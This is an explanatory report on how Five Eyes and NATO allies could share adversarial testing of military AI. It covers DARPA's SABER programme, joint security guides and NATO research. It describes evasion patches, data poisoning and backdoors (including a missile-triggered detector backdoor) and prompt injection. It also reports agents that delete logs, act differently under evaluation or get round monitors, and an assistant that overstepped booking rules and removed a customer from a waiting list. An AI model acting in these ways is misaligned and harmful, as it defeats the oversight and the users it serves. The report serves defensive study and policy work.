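# Five Eyes and NATO cooperation on adversarial testing of defence AI

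## What is adversarial testing of military AI, and what could allies share?

Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, means testing a system by attacking it as an enemy would. The attackers are the red team, and the people who build or run the system are the blue team. Armed forces have tested computer networks this way for many years. They now also use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out vehicles in drone video, steer robots across rough ground, sort intelligence and advise commanders. An enemy will try to make that AI fail. The countries of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership and of NATO often fight together and buy much of their equipment from the same companies, so they could share some of the testing.

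### A drone under attack

One example of military AI is a small reconnaissance drone whose camera feeds an image recogniser, a model trained on thousands of labelled pictures to mark vehicles in video. A radio link connects the drone to a pilot, satellites provide its position, and its owner updates the software between flights.

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, runs a programme called SABER, which aims to build a red team for battlefield AI that can serve as an example for others. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a set of slides for prospective contractors by the programme's manager (Bastian, 2025), marks eight points where an attacker could target such a system, between the landscape in front of the sensors and the finished model.

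A red team can attack a model through its input. For example, it can compute a pattern, print it and lay it on the roof of a lorry so that image-recognition software fails to detect the vehicle. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack catalogue of the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), cites similar failures in civilian systems, in which altered images made vision software mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs and sent autonomous vehicles into oncoming lanes. The red team can also interfere with the camera or its feed to the onboard computer.

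The team can also start months earlier by attacking the training data. It might place decoys where the drone's owner collects footage, or break into the database and change the labels. A subtler method is to plant a backdoor, using a few doctored pictures to train the model to associate a harmless-looking mark with the label "civilian lorry". The model then works normally until the mark appears on a tank, which it misidentifies as a lorry.

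An intruder who reaches the update server can also attack the software, by replacing the model file with a corrupted one or tampering with the program that runs it. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) tells bidders that the red team may attack host software and communication paths, as long as this degrades the AI's output.

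The radio and satellite links come last. Jamming the pilot's radio is ordinary electronic warfare and does not in itself involve AI. But developers are adding AI to drones so that they can finish a mission after the radio fails, and the drone then depends on its recogniser. In Bastian's plan for a drone exercise, the red team first cuts out the human pilot by electronic means, then manipulates the data that the drone's autonomy depends on.

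Bastian separates the route of an attack from its effect. If a team hacks a sensor and the recogniser then mislabels a tank, the route is a cyber attack and the effect is an AI failure, so SABER counts it. If a team jams the video and the pilot's screen goes blank, both route and effect are conventional, and SABER leaves that to other testers. This distinction keeps the programme from becoming a general cyber exercise, but a system could do well in an AI red-team test and still be easy to stop by conventional means.

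That second possibility is plausible. For *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, an Atlantic Council study done with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, Kunertova (2026) asked experts which attacks on military AI they thought most likely. They named blinding surveillance sensors, confusing algorithms with misinformation that fits no pattern, cutting undersea cables, and spying on suppliers' laboratories. None of these needs a mathematically crafted patch. The same experts considered the human user the weakest part of the overall system, weaker than the data or the algorithms.

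### Names for the attacks

The pattern on the lorry's roof is an evasion attack, in which the attacker changes the input to a deployed model so that it gives a wrong output. The false labels, the backdoor and the swapped model file are examples of poisoning, where the attacker corrupts the training data or the model before deployment so that the model later fails in the way the attacker wants.

Prompt injection is an attack on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and "agents" that carry out tasks with software tools. The attacker hides instructions in text that the model will process. *From Traditional to Agentic AI* (Columbus, 2026) gives the example of an email summariser hijacked by the footer of a booking confirmation. A military equivalent would be a planted message that redirects the tool an intelligence officer uses to summarise intercepts.

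In model theft, the attacker steals the model's file or rebuilds a working copy by sending the original thousands of queries and recording the answers. A copy is useful mainly because attacks built against one model tend to work on others, a property called transferability. An enemy who cannot access the drone's recogniser can practise on a similar model and hope that the pattern also works on the drone's.

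Testers also differ in how much they know about the system. In white-box testing, the red team can see the model's inner workings and perhaps its training data. In black-box testing, it can only send inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box testing lies in between. DARPA told bidders that SABER would try all three plus a "hidden-box" level, apparently meaning that the team cannot even query the system. An enemy who has never captured the drone may be unable to find a weakness that a white-box team finds in a week. An ally who receives a test result therefore needs to know how much access the testers had to judge how serious the weakness is.

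CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, distinguishes AI systems compromised by an adversary from misaligned ones, which pursue goals their makers did not intend. Misalignment can arise in training with no enemy involved. CNAS adds that compromised and misaligned models may behave much alike in practice, and that many of the same tools help detect both.

### A young practice, even at home

In March 2025 the United States, the largest military power in either alliance, had little to share. Bastian's slides set out six phases through which the US Defense Department tests the cyber security of its systems, from understanding the requirements to a full adversarial assessment, but red-teaming phases did not exist for AI security. According to the slides, the department lacked proper guidelines for certifying and employing AI red teams, a testing ground where such teams could combine cyber, physical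 and digital attacks, tested procedures for chaining those attacks together, and adequate tools.

Bastian was pitching a programme to fill these gaps, which is a reason to treat the absolute claims with some care. Tests may also have been done without established phases. But Stanley-Lockman had already made a similar complaint in *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* (2021), writing that existing test methods would not work for all AI techniques, especially deep learning, and that AI systems would need testing against adversarial attack. Most published attacks came from the laboratory, where, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025), researchers usually had full control of the data and full access to the AI.

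SABER's answer is two exercises in realistic conditions, one with a self-driving ground vehicle and one with a drone. Each lasts nine months, with trials at the end of months one, three, six and nine. The blue team tries to raise the vehicle's average speed over difficult ground, or the drone's rate of successful missions, and the red team tries to bring it down. Bastian scores the red team's effectiveness, R, as follows:

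R = 1 / (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

Here P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without attack, T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, each on a normalised scale, and the three weights θ add up to one. Suppose a vehicle averages 20 km/h undisturbed and 5 km/h under attack. P is then 0.25. With equal weights, and with T and C both at 0.5, R comes to 2.4. If the team learns to prepare the same attack in half the time and at half the cost, R rises to 4, although the vehicle goes no slower than before. The programme wants R to reach 20 per cent above its starting value by the third trial, with 40 per cent as the goal for the fourth. (For the drone, the slides enter the mission failure rate as the figure under attack, which would turn the ratio upside down. The formula works only with the success rate.)

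Little of what followed is public. In February 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* reported a $3.9 million SABER contract for BAE Systems Electronic Systems, part of the British defence company's American arm. DARPA's undated *SABER* page still describes a limited ability to assess deployed military AI and calls the operational risks largely unknown. DARPA does not appear to have published results from either exercise. The programme has a 24-month schedule and has probably not finished, and the department may have written test phases that it has not made public. On the public evidence, the United States had no established practice and is now paying to develop one.

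SABER also leaves out language models, which are a large part of the problem. DARPA told a bidder that they were out of scope and that the programme deals with "discriminative" AI, which classifies what sensors pick up. Yet the US Army is planning teams of AI agents to defend its networks. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026) quotes an Army official who feared that vulnerable agents would give attackers more places to get in. SABER will not test for prompt injection, the obvious danger to such agents.

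### Four overlapping groups

The Five Eyes is an intelligence-sharing partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. NATO is a defence alliance of 32 North American and European countries. The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP) links defence scientists from the Five Eyes countries. AUKUS is a defence partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and its Pillar II covers advanced technologies, including AI.

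Only the United Kingdom and the United States belong to all four groups. Canada is not in AUKUS, Australia is not in NATO, and New Zealand is in neither. The other 29 NATO members belong to none of the three smaller groups. A test result shared only within TTCP therefore does not reach Poland or Germany, whose troops might be standing next to the tested system, and Australia does not automatically receive NATO documents.

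### Why allies would share, and why they hold back

One reason for allies to share what they learn from adversarial testing is that their systems are becoming connected. Kunertova describes a "digital backbone" that NATO allies are building to combine data from land, air, sea, space and cyberspace into one picture. If an enemy learns to hide tanks from one country's drones, the tanks will be missing from the picture every ally sees. Bresnick and Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, argue that the spread of AI analysis makes corrupting an opponent's data a military strategy in its own right. They note that US forces have used one such tool, the Maven Smart System, for targeting decisions in the Iran conflict.

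Allies may also depend on related models. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the US policy institute IAPS, notes that military decision-support tools rely partly on commercial models, and that Anthropic's Claude is reportedly built into Maven. NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, describes American dominance of both the AI industry and the military use of AI, and urges European allies to build their own AI ecosystem. Until they do, many of them will be running American models or models derived from them. Because attacks transfer, a weakness that one country finds may well exist in its neighbour's system too. There is no public information on how often this is true of fielded military systems, and two models from the same family can differ a good deal after each owner has retrained its copy.

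The stakes are the subject of a study by the research institute RAND Europe, which the British foreign ministry supported. RAND Europe's *Implications of Adversarial AI on strategic stability* (2026) rests on a literature review, interviews, an expert workshop, five attack scenarios and a review of existing rules. The researchers concluded that every military AI capability is at the same time a new attack surface, and they described four ways in which this could make war more likely or harder to contain:

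- If others believe that a country's AI is vulnerable, its deterrent loses credibility.
- If AI is easier to attack than to defend, aggressors gain.
- If nobody can tell an attack from a malfunction, a crisis can escalate by mistake.
- If the techniques spread to non-state groups, it becomes harder to establish who is responsible.

The researchers offer expert judgements about these mechanisms but do not measure how likely each one is, and they acknowledge that the threat to stability may come only in the longer term. Their judgements give allies reasons both for and against sharing. Allies who had seen how each other's systems fail under attack would be better able to tell sabotage from a fault. But if an ally's report of a serious weakness leaked, it would damage deterrence in the way the first point describes.

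RAND Europe and Kunertova also disagree, at least in emphasis, about how new the vulnerabilities of military AI are. Kunertova holds that they are the same in kind as existing cyber risks and that only the consequences are greater. If so, allies could share AI weaknesses through the channels they already use for software flaws. The drone case suggests that this is partly right. Break-ins at the database and the update server are familiar cyber problems, but a printed pattern on a roof is not, and it may have no quick fix. A programmer can often fix an ordinary software flaw with a few lines of code, whereas the owner of a misled recogniser may have to collect new data, retrain the model and test it again, and a slightly different pattern might still mislead it.

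Allies hold back mainly because what they share could leak and help an enemy. A method is a way of attacking or measuring AI that can be described without naming any fielded system, and it gives an enemy fairly little. A finding is a result about a particular system, such as a weakness and how the testers triggered it, and it can show an enemy how to attack that system. Each additional reader makes a leak more likely, and the attack may keep working for as long as the model is in service. Kunertova advises NATO to keep its sensitive AI a black box to adversaries, but not to those inside the alliance who must answer for it.

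Red-team tools can also be used to attack an adversary's systems. When a bidder asked whether SABER could include ways of attacking an adversary's AI-enabled drones, DARPA replied that this was "certainly within scope". A country that shares its findings may therefore reveal what it can do to an enemy's or an ally's systems. SABER is a Secret-level programme, and its rules restrict sharing by default. Participants in the exercises need security clearances, foreign students may take part only if they are US persons and are firewalled from classified work, and DARPA must approve any publication in advance.

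### Seven steps of cooperation

Allies can cooperate in several ways that fall between publishing advice and trusting another country's verdict on a weapon. The seven steps below are in rough order of how demanding each is for the country that shares. No alliance has adopted this scale, and countries need not follow the steps in order. For example, a buyer might gain the right to test attacks on an imported drone without ever seeing the maker's own findings.

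1. Common public advice. Governments publish the same guidance for anyone to read, as the Five Eyes cyber security agencies have done on securing AI. NIST's attack catalogue comes close to this step, since one of its authors works at the UK AI Security Institute and its stated purpose is to establish a common language. That language has some way to go. Romansky (2026), in *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration*, finds that governments and militaries still lack common definitions and shared data on military AI.

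2. Shared research and methods. Scientists from several countries work out how to attack or measure AI without touching anybody's fielded equipment. The Atlantic Council study for NATO's chief scientist is a modest example: it ranked likely attacks at an unclassified workshop.

3. Joint trials. Two or more countries bring systems to one event and attack them there, so that everyone present sees at least part of what happens. Stanley-Lockman described a legal basis for this in 2021, the Multinational Test and Evaluation Program of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States.

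4. Shared test sites and data. Under US test agreements of the same family, one country can use another's facilities and pay by the test. Stanley-Lockman saw this as a faster route than building joint sites, which run into budget disputes. It can also demand less candour than a joint trial, because a visiting team may be able to rent the range and take its results home.

5. Disclosure of findings on a named national system. Britain, say, tells Norway that a certain printed pattern hides vehicles from the recogniser on a drone in British service, and hands over the pattern. Governments would normally keep such an exchange secret, so the lack of public examples proves little.

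6. A right to attack-test a partner's system. The buyer of a foreign drone may set its own red team on it, ideally with access to the model. An older US programme, Foreign Comparative Testing, does something milder: it tries out allied technology that US forces might buy, and by 2021 some 280 of its projects over 40 years had led to purchases. A manufacturer that welcomes a trial of its product may be much less willing to let a customer's experts take the model apart.

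7. Acceptance of a partner's result. Denmark, for instance, fields a drone on the strength of a British red-team report and does not repeat the work. The German Marshall Fund (2026) warns that without at least a baseline standard for specific military uses of AI, allies will struggle to field systems that work together, and the same gap makes it hard to rely on one another's tests. Two countries using Bastian's formula with different weights would give the same attack different scores. There is a technical obstacle as well. As Stanley-Lockman explains, testers can validate a deep-learning system only for the context in which they assess it, so a recogniser that withstood attack in the Arizona desert may still fail in Norwegian snow.

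## What do the joint Five Eyes guides say about red-teaming AI?

Public advice is the least demanding form of cooperation on the seven-step scale, and the Five Eyes cyber security agencies have issued a lot of it on AI. Six of their joint documents bear on testing. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) led the first, *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, published in November 2023. The next two, *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) and *AI Data Security* (2025), came from the NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) then led *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), on industrial control systems. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) covers AI agents. In June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security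 agencies signed a three-page statement on AI and cyber risk.

| Document and lead | Signed by | Written for | When to test | Who tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure development, Nov 2023 (UK NCSC, with CISA) | 23 agencies from 18 countries | Providers of AI systems | Before release and at major updates | The provider |
| Secure deployment, Apr 2024 (NSA) | 7 agencies, all Five Eyes countries | Organisations running AI that others built | After modification, before deployment, at each new version | The organisation, plus outside experts |
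| Data security, May 2025 (NSA) | 6 agencies, no Canadian one | Defence contractors, national security systems, US civilian agencies, critical infrastructure | At validation, and again when new data enters the model | Not specified |
| Industrial control, Dec 2025 (CISA, with Australia) | 9 agencies: Five Eyes, Germany, Netherlands | Critical infrastructure operators | Before live use if possible, then continuously | The operator |
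| AI agents, May 2026 (Australian Signals Directorate) | 6 agencies, all Five Eyes countries | Government, critical infrastructure, industry | During development and regularly in operation | Developers, vendors and operators |
| Leaders' statement, June 2026 (Five Eyes cyber security agencies) | Heads of 6 agencies, all Five Eyes countries | Boards and executives | No advice on testing AI; test incident plans | The organisation |

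There is at least one other joint guide, the earlier *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*. CISA's April 2024 notice, *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely*, refers readers to it, and the NSA and its partners took some of their advice on login security and backups from it.

### A condition of release

The 2023 guidelines address "providers", meaning anyone who develops an AI system and sells it or puts it into service under their own name. The definition includes public authorities, so a defence ministry that trained its own image recogniser would count. Providers should release a system only after "appropriate and effective security evaluation such as benchmarking and red teaming". Benchmarking means scoring a system on a standard set of tasks. Providers should also tell users about known limitations and likely failures. The agencies exclude tests of safety and fairness from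 the guidelines.

The joint Five Eyes guides do not describe how to red-team AI. The closest they come is a reading list of free software, including IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and the University of Toronto's CleverHans, which testers can use to alter an image so that a recogniser mislabels a vehicle. They also recommend that providers test a major update as they would a new version, because changing the data, the model or its prompts can change how the system behaves. A drone whose owner updates its software between flights could therefore need a lot of testing.

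The guidelines recommend both sharing test results and protecting them. Providers should join information-sharing communities, let outside researchers look for vulnerabilities and, when needed, publish bulletins about them. But the agencies also list assessments of a system's failure modes among the assets that a provider should protect, since they may help an attacker. A software company can usually do both by fixing a flaw before publishing it. The owner of a military recogniser with a flaw that has no quick fix may have to choose between disclosing the flaw and keeping it secret.

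Ten of the 18 signatory countries belong to NATO, which makes this the joint guide with the widest support inside the alliance. The other signatories include Chile, Israel, Japan and Nigeria. A public text that so many governments had to agree on was unlikely to cover attack methods in much detail. Companies also contributed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir, which makes the Maven software that NATO has bought. Some of the contributors therefore sell AI to allied forces.

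### The NSA's AI Security Center

The American guides came from the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center, which General Paul Nakasone, then the agency's director, announced in 2023 to bring together its work on AI security. According to the U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*, the centre was to become the focal point for best practices, "evaluation methodology and risk frameworks" for national security bodies and the defence industry, and to work with "select foreign partners". Schneier reports in *NSA AI Security Center* that it was set up because an NSA study had identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security problem. Nakasone also wanted the centre to draw on foreign intelligence, which few other writers of AI guidance can do.

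*Deploying AI Systems Securely* was the first publication from the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center. NSA (2024) said it was intended to support defence contractors and the owners of "National Security Systems", which under US law include systems that handle classified defence information, serve the command of military forces or form an integral part of a weapon. The guide is for organisations that run AI built by somebody else, on their own premises or in a private cloud. New Zealand NCSC (2024) stressed in its notice that the guide applies most to "high-threat, high-value environments" and does not apply to organisations using AI that others deploy for them.

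The centre and its partners recommend testing on three occasions. After any modification, the organisation should test the model for robustness, accuracy and vulnerabilities, using techniques such as "adversarial testing". When the system is ready to deploy, outside experts should audit it and carry out penetration tests. Before switching to a new version of the model, the organisation should run a full evaluation to check that accuracy, performance and security are "within acceptable limits", which it has to define itself.

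Other advice in the guide would help a red team prepare. The organisation should require the developer to supply a threat model, a written account of who might attack the system and how. It should also inspect imported models in an isolated environment before using them, which may reveal malicious code in a doctored file.

The line about outside experts is ambiguous. A penetration test normally means trying to break into a network, and a team could do that thoroughly without ever showing the model an altered image. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* seems to mean something broader, because the two works it cites at this point are about AI red-teaming: Jessica Ji's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* (2023) and a paper by Michael Feffer and colleagues on generative AI. But a contractor who ordered only a network test could still claim to have followed the advice.

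By November 2026 the centre had been renamed NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, with a mission to detect and counter vulnerabilities that affect the United States "and our allies". On its web page, the centre promises to develop, evaluate and promote best practices, and lists industry, academia, the US intelligence agencies and other government partners as collaborators. The page no longer singles out foreign partners, though that may only be a change of wording. None of the joint guides that the centre led contains an evaluation methodology of the kind that Nakasone described. The NSA may have a classified one, and may have shared it with allies.

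### Poisoned data and industrial machinery

*AI Data Security* deals mainly with poisoning. No Canadian agency signed it, and nobody appears to have publicly explained why. It mentions adversarial testing under "Verify & Validate" in a table of life-cycle stages, and the agencies say an owner must repeat this stage each time new data or user feedback enters the model.

The sheet describes some attacks in unusual detail. Some large image collections are lists of web links, and some of the linked sites have lapsed. An attacker can buy the expired addresses and put different pictures there, so that whoever downloads the collection next trains on the attacker's material. The agencies say an effective attack usually costs about $1,000, and as little as $60 for one collection. They also cite an attack on Wikipedia, which publishes copies of its content at known times. An attacker makes false edits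 just before the copy, too late for anyone to correct them. The agencies quote an estimate that this could corrupt as much as 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia.

The defence against the first attack is easy to check. Whoever compiles the collection attaches a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, to each item, and the user discards any item that no longer matches its hash. A red team could swap a few pictures and see whether the user's software rejects them. Filtering bad data out of large collections in general is much harder. The agencies find it "impractical to prescribe precise methods" for this and describe the task as a "best-effort endeavor".

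The guides' rule of thumb for recognising an attack is weaker. If a model's performance declines slowly, the cause is probably data drift, meaning that the world has changed since training. If it changes abruptly, somebody may be tampering with the model. But a planted backdoor causes neither symptom until the attacker triggers it, so an owner who relied on monitoring would miss it. That is a good reason to attack-test the model as well.

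The sheet also says that buyers should strongly consider asking suppliers for a formal certificate that a model or dataset is free of known compromised data, and that suppliers should ideally provide test results showing that their filtering works. Defence ministries are used to asking for this kind of paperwork, but a certificate that covers only known problems offers little protection against an enemy whose tampering has not been detected.

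The December 2025 guide applies similar thinking to AI in power plants, factories and water systems. It advises operators to try the AI on test equipment before connecting it to live machinery, if they can. New Zealand's NCSC, summarising the advice, tells them to "continuously test and evaluate AI models". In the guide's worked example, a fictional company wants AI to predict failures in an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The company's measures of success are 25 per cent less downtime, 15 per cent lower maintenance costs and a 10 per cent gain in the equipment's overall effectiveness. These measures would show whether the system is worth having, but not how it performs when somebody falsifies the sensor readings.

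Under the same guide's disclosure clause, a vendor should report ordinary software vulnerabilities and also tell the operator if it finds any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The second kind of disclosure would cover a good part of what an AI red team finds.

### When the AI has privileges of its own

An AI agent can have passwords, access to files and permission to send messages or spend money. A successful attack on it therefore leads directly to an action, with no human user in between to notice something odd. Much of the May 2026 guide from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners deals with this problem.

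In one of the guides' scenarios, an organisation lets an agent handle purchasing and gives it broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An intruder breaks into a minor tool connected to the agent and gains all the agent's privileges, including the power to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent did the work. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy". In another scenario, a malicious insider makes a plausible request, asking an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, even though the insider has no authority over them. A red team that examined the model but ignored its permissions would miss the fault.

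This guide's short section on red-teaming opens with a recommendation: "Organisations should use red teaming to assess the security and resilience of AI agents." Developers should first try the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. They should look for loopholes, unintended behaviour and unexpected abilities, and test several agents together. The agencies also suggest chaos testing, which means deliberately breaking parts of a system to see how the rest responds.

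The guide also advises evaluators to take several responses to the same prompt and select the best, which helps show what an agent can do as well as what it usually does. They should repeat the tests with more and less autonomy, with different tools, and with and without other agents. Once the agent is in service, the operator should hold regular "red team exercises specifically targeting agentic behaviours" and check whether the agent can get round its monitors, filters and human approvals.

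The 2023 guidelines tied red-teaming to release and to major updates. By 2026 the agencies had made it a recurring duty, shared by developers and operators, for as long as the system is in use. In 2023 they wanted red teams to look for what an attacker could do to a model. The 2026 guide adds what an agent may do with no attacker involved, such as switching off security updates because someone told it to keep a server running without interruption. The guide therefore covers both compromised and misaligned systems, which CNAS treats as distinct.

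Testing for the second kind of fault is difficult because agents may behave differently under evaluation, so an agent could pass in the sandbox and misbehave in service. The guide recommends varying the time and setting of tests, which may help somewhat. The agencies write that existing evaluations can give different results after small changes of wording and only partly reproduce real conditions, and that these gaps make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible".

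This admission is compatible with the guide's advice to test at nearly every stage, because a red team can find faults without being able to show that none remain. The agencies therefore advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Military users may not follow that advice. The agencies note in the introduction that agents increasingly work in the defence sector and support mission-critical capabilities, and the US Army's planned network-defence agents would hardly count as low-risk.

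In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again recommended regular red-teaming and adversarial testing of agents, this time on its own. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports a small case from the following month, in which an AI assistant booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved either step, and the assistant could not undo the removal. Australian officials cited the case as an example of the unintended behaviour that the May guide had warned about.

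In the leaders' statement of June 2026, the six agency heads warn that frontier AI will transform cyber attack and defence within months. They tell boards to reduce the number of exposed systems, install security updates faster, replace unsupported equipment and "test response plans". They discuss AI as a tool for attackers and defenders, but do not ask anyone to red-team an AI system. The most senior of the six documents is the least useful to an AI tester, probably because its signatories were by then more worried about attacks carried out with AI than about attacks on it. The United States issued a later warning about attacks on AI models without its Five Eyes partners. NSA's *News & Highlights* lists a September 2026 advisory, issued with the FBI and CISA, on Chinese companies copying American models through "distillation", which means training a new model on another model's answers.

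### Following the guides with a military drone

None of these documents is binding. CISA (2023) presented the first guidelines as a complement to the voluntary commitments AI companies had made to the US government. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) says that defence contractors and owners of National Security Systems "are encouraged to review" the data sheet. The British-led guidelines disclaim liability, and the Australian-led guide describes its material as "of a general nature". A defence ministry could make any of this advice compulsory for a supplier by writing it into a contract, but it would first have to turn the advice into requirements an inspector could check.

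Whether the guides cover weapons depends partly on definition. The NSA addressed its two guides to the owners of National Security Systems, some of which are weapons or carry classified data. However, the worked examples in the series come from purchasing, customer support and generator maintenance. None involves a sensor that an enemy can dazzle, deceive with camouflage, or capture and take apart.

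The general guides do not specify how much access testers should have, how long they should work, in what weather, or how often a recogniser may fail. Suppose Norway buys a reconnaissance drone and its staff try to follow all the general advice. They ask the maker for a threat model and a certificate about the training data, red-team the drone's recogniser before it enters service, hire outside experts, and test again after each update. The red team could lay ten printed patterns on a lorry and finish by the evening, or it could spend a month with full access to the model, computing patterns designed to defeat it. Both would be adversarial testing as the agencies use the term, but the same drone might pass the first test and fail the second.

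The NSA, which is part of the US Defense Department, published its deployment guide eleven months before Bastian complained that the department lacked proper guidelines for AI red teams. Bastian plainly did not consider the public guide sufficient.

The guides are no more specific about passing results between governments. The 2023 text relies on bulletins and public vulnerability numbers, which suit commercial software. The 2026 guide calls for researchers and practitioners to "share evaluation findings" so that security practice improves "across the field", and to compile threat information with AI developers and governments. The agency heads call their partnership "deep and transparent" and mention sharing cyber threat information. That normally means information about attackers and their methods, which a country can share freely without disclosing weaknesses in its own equipment. The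 documents do not describe a classified channel for the five governments to share findings about military AI, though one may exist.

### The case for general advice

The agencies' first aim was to change how developers behave. They argued in 2023 that users of AI usually lack the access and expertise to judge its security, so providers should take responsibility for it. In a statement that UK NCSC published when it announced the guidelines, Alejandro Mayorkas, then US Secretary of Homeland Security, called them a "historic agreement" that developers must invest in protecting customers at each stage of design and development. UK NCSC officials linked the guidelines to that month's AI summit at Bletchley Park, where governments had endorsed building security in from the start. Public advice with 23 signatures also gives companies that sell in many countries a single set of expectations, which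 a secret document could not do.

The agencies also argue that no single procedure would suit every organisation. Attackers differ in skill and method, so each organisation has to fit the advice to its own uses and threats. AI security is changing quickly, and the agencies say best practice will change with it. In the 2026 guide they add that organisations should handle AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks, not as a separate discipline, which reduces the need for a special AI test. They may also have a reason they do not give, which is that an enemy could use a published pass mark for a military system to judge how thoroughly it had been tested and how much more effort an attack would need.

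Critics can answer that nobody can fail a test with no stated standard. Phrases such as "appropriate and effective", "within acceptable limits" and "when appropriate and possible" leave the decision to the organisation being tested. Forrester's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies' Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS* welcomes the authority that six national agencies lend to the May 2026 guide, then offers the firm's own framework for putting it into practice. The lack of a standard is a real gap, although Forrester sells advice and has an interest in finding such gaps.

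Rapid change is a fair reason not to prescribe fixed attack recipes, which would soon be out of date, but a weaker reason for saying so little about what testers should record. The general guides could have asked every red team to record how much access it had, how long it worked, what it tried and under what conditions the system failed. Such a record would stay useful as methods changed, and an ally who received it could at least distinguish an afternoon of testing with ten attack patterns from a month of testing with full access.

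## What have NATO research groups learned about attacks on military AI?

Allies could compare red-teaming exercises of different lengths only if their scientists first agreed on what to measure. NATO already has a forum for that kind of work, its Science and Technology Organization (STO). By 2021, STO groups were studying how an enemy might corrupt or mislead machine learning, and two more groups began work on the subject in 2024. So far they have published more questions and lists of threats than measured results. The STO does not appear to have published an attack on any named system in military service, though it may hold such work at a restricted level.

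### How an STO activity works

Most STO research is voluntary work by national experts. According to NATO STO's *CPoW 2024*, the public edition of its Collaborative Programme of Work, about 5,000 scientists, engineers and analysts take part, and 343 activities were under way at the start of 2024. Some partner countries outside NATO can join. Each country pays for its own experts and so decides how much they contribute. The Information Systems Technology panel, one of seven committees, does much of the work on AI security, and its project numbers begin with IST.

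A project starts with an idea from a country, a scientist or a NATO body. At least four countries have to support it, and the panel must then endorse it unanimously. If the panel is unsure whether the idea is feasible, it can set up an exploratory team, usually for a year, to scope the work. Trifiletti writes in *NATO Leverages MITRE’s AI Expertise* that such a team needs support from two countries rather than four. The threshold may be lower because STO does not formally count exploratory teams among its technical teams.

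A more mature idea becomes a research task group. The panel needs approval from STO's board of senior national science officials, which is given automatically if none of them objects within two weeks. The group can run for up to three years and may hold field trials. It usually produces a technical report or a demonstration at the end. The unanimity rule lets any country on the panel stop a project. This probably favours topics that experts can discuss without exposing weaknesses in anyone's equipment.

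NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO) puts its publicly releasable papers on its website, but some unclassified papers are restricted. The *NATO Chief Scientist Report* (2022), which reviews STO's AI research from 2010 to 2021, is marked NATO UNCLASSIFIED. Under that marking, only NATO, member governments, their contractors and recipients approved by STO's national coordinators should receive it. The report is nevertheless on Issuu, a public document-hosting site, so either someone cleared it later or the rule isn't strictly followed.

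Organisers seem to set a project's classification level before it begins. VTÚ's *Navrhy novych aktivit NATO STO podzim 2024* (2024), a list of proposals from a Czech military research institute, gives each entry a two-letter code. A study of severe bleeding in combat casualties is marked UU, probably for "unclassified, unlimited", while one on chaplains and spiritual well-being is marked NU, probably for NATO UNCLASSIFIED. An NU code evidently does not mean that a project involves military secrets, but it does mean that outsiders may never see the report.

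### A missile that the detector ignores

*Robustness of Artificial Intelligence for Hybrid Warfare* (de Marchi, Sharp and colleagues, 2021), one of the earlier public works on the subject, sets out the aims of a research task group. Its ten authors came from eight countries, and it won the best paper award at IST-190, an STO symposium on AI, machine learning and big data in hybrid operations, which mix military force with means such as sabotage and propaganda. The authors complained that many projects looked at how to manipulate machine learning and too few at how to build systems that withstand manipulation. They thought building such systems might require a fundamental change in how developers train, test and validate them.

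Their main example is a missile warning system. A supplier, or someone who has tampered with the supplier's data, could train the detector to report nothing when it encounters one type of missile but work properly against every other type. The buyer receives a finished model that is too large and complex for anyone to find the flaw by examining it. The missile itself triggers this backdoor, so the enemy does not have to add a mark to anything.

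The group planned to study how somebody could train such a flaw into a model, how developers could prevent it, and how suppliers must document a system to protect customers from it. The last question matters most to the majority of NATO members, which import much of their equipment and have no say in how the maker trains it. The supplier certificates that the NSA and its partners recommended four years later would not have helped the buyer of this detector.

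de Marchi and colleagues also considered attacks on a system in use. Military sensors increasingly feed their data straight into software for fast analysis, and the authors wanted that input to be unpredictable enough that an enemy could not prepare convincing fakes. A radar, for example, might vary its pulses so that a false echo built for one pattern no longer matches the next.

Their other concern was accountability. After a wrong decision, investigators need records that show what the system recommended and whether that was reasonable given the information it had at the time. The researchers expected this to be hardest with "dynamic" models, which continue to learn in use, because the version that made the mistake may no longer exist when an inquiry begins. They argued that such systems would have to do much more than give the "take it or leave it" answers of the time. The same records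 would help an ally tell sabotage from a malfunction.

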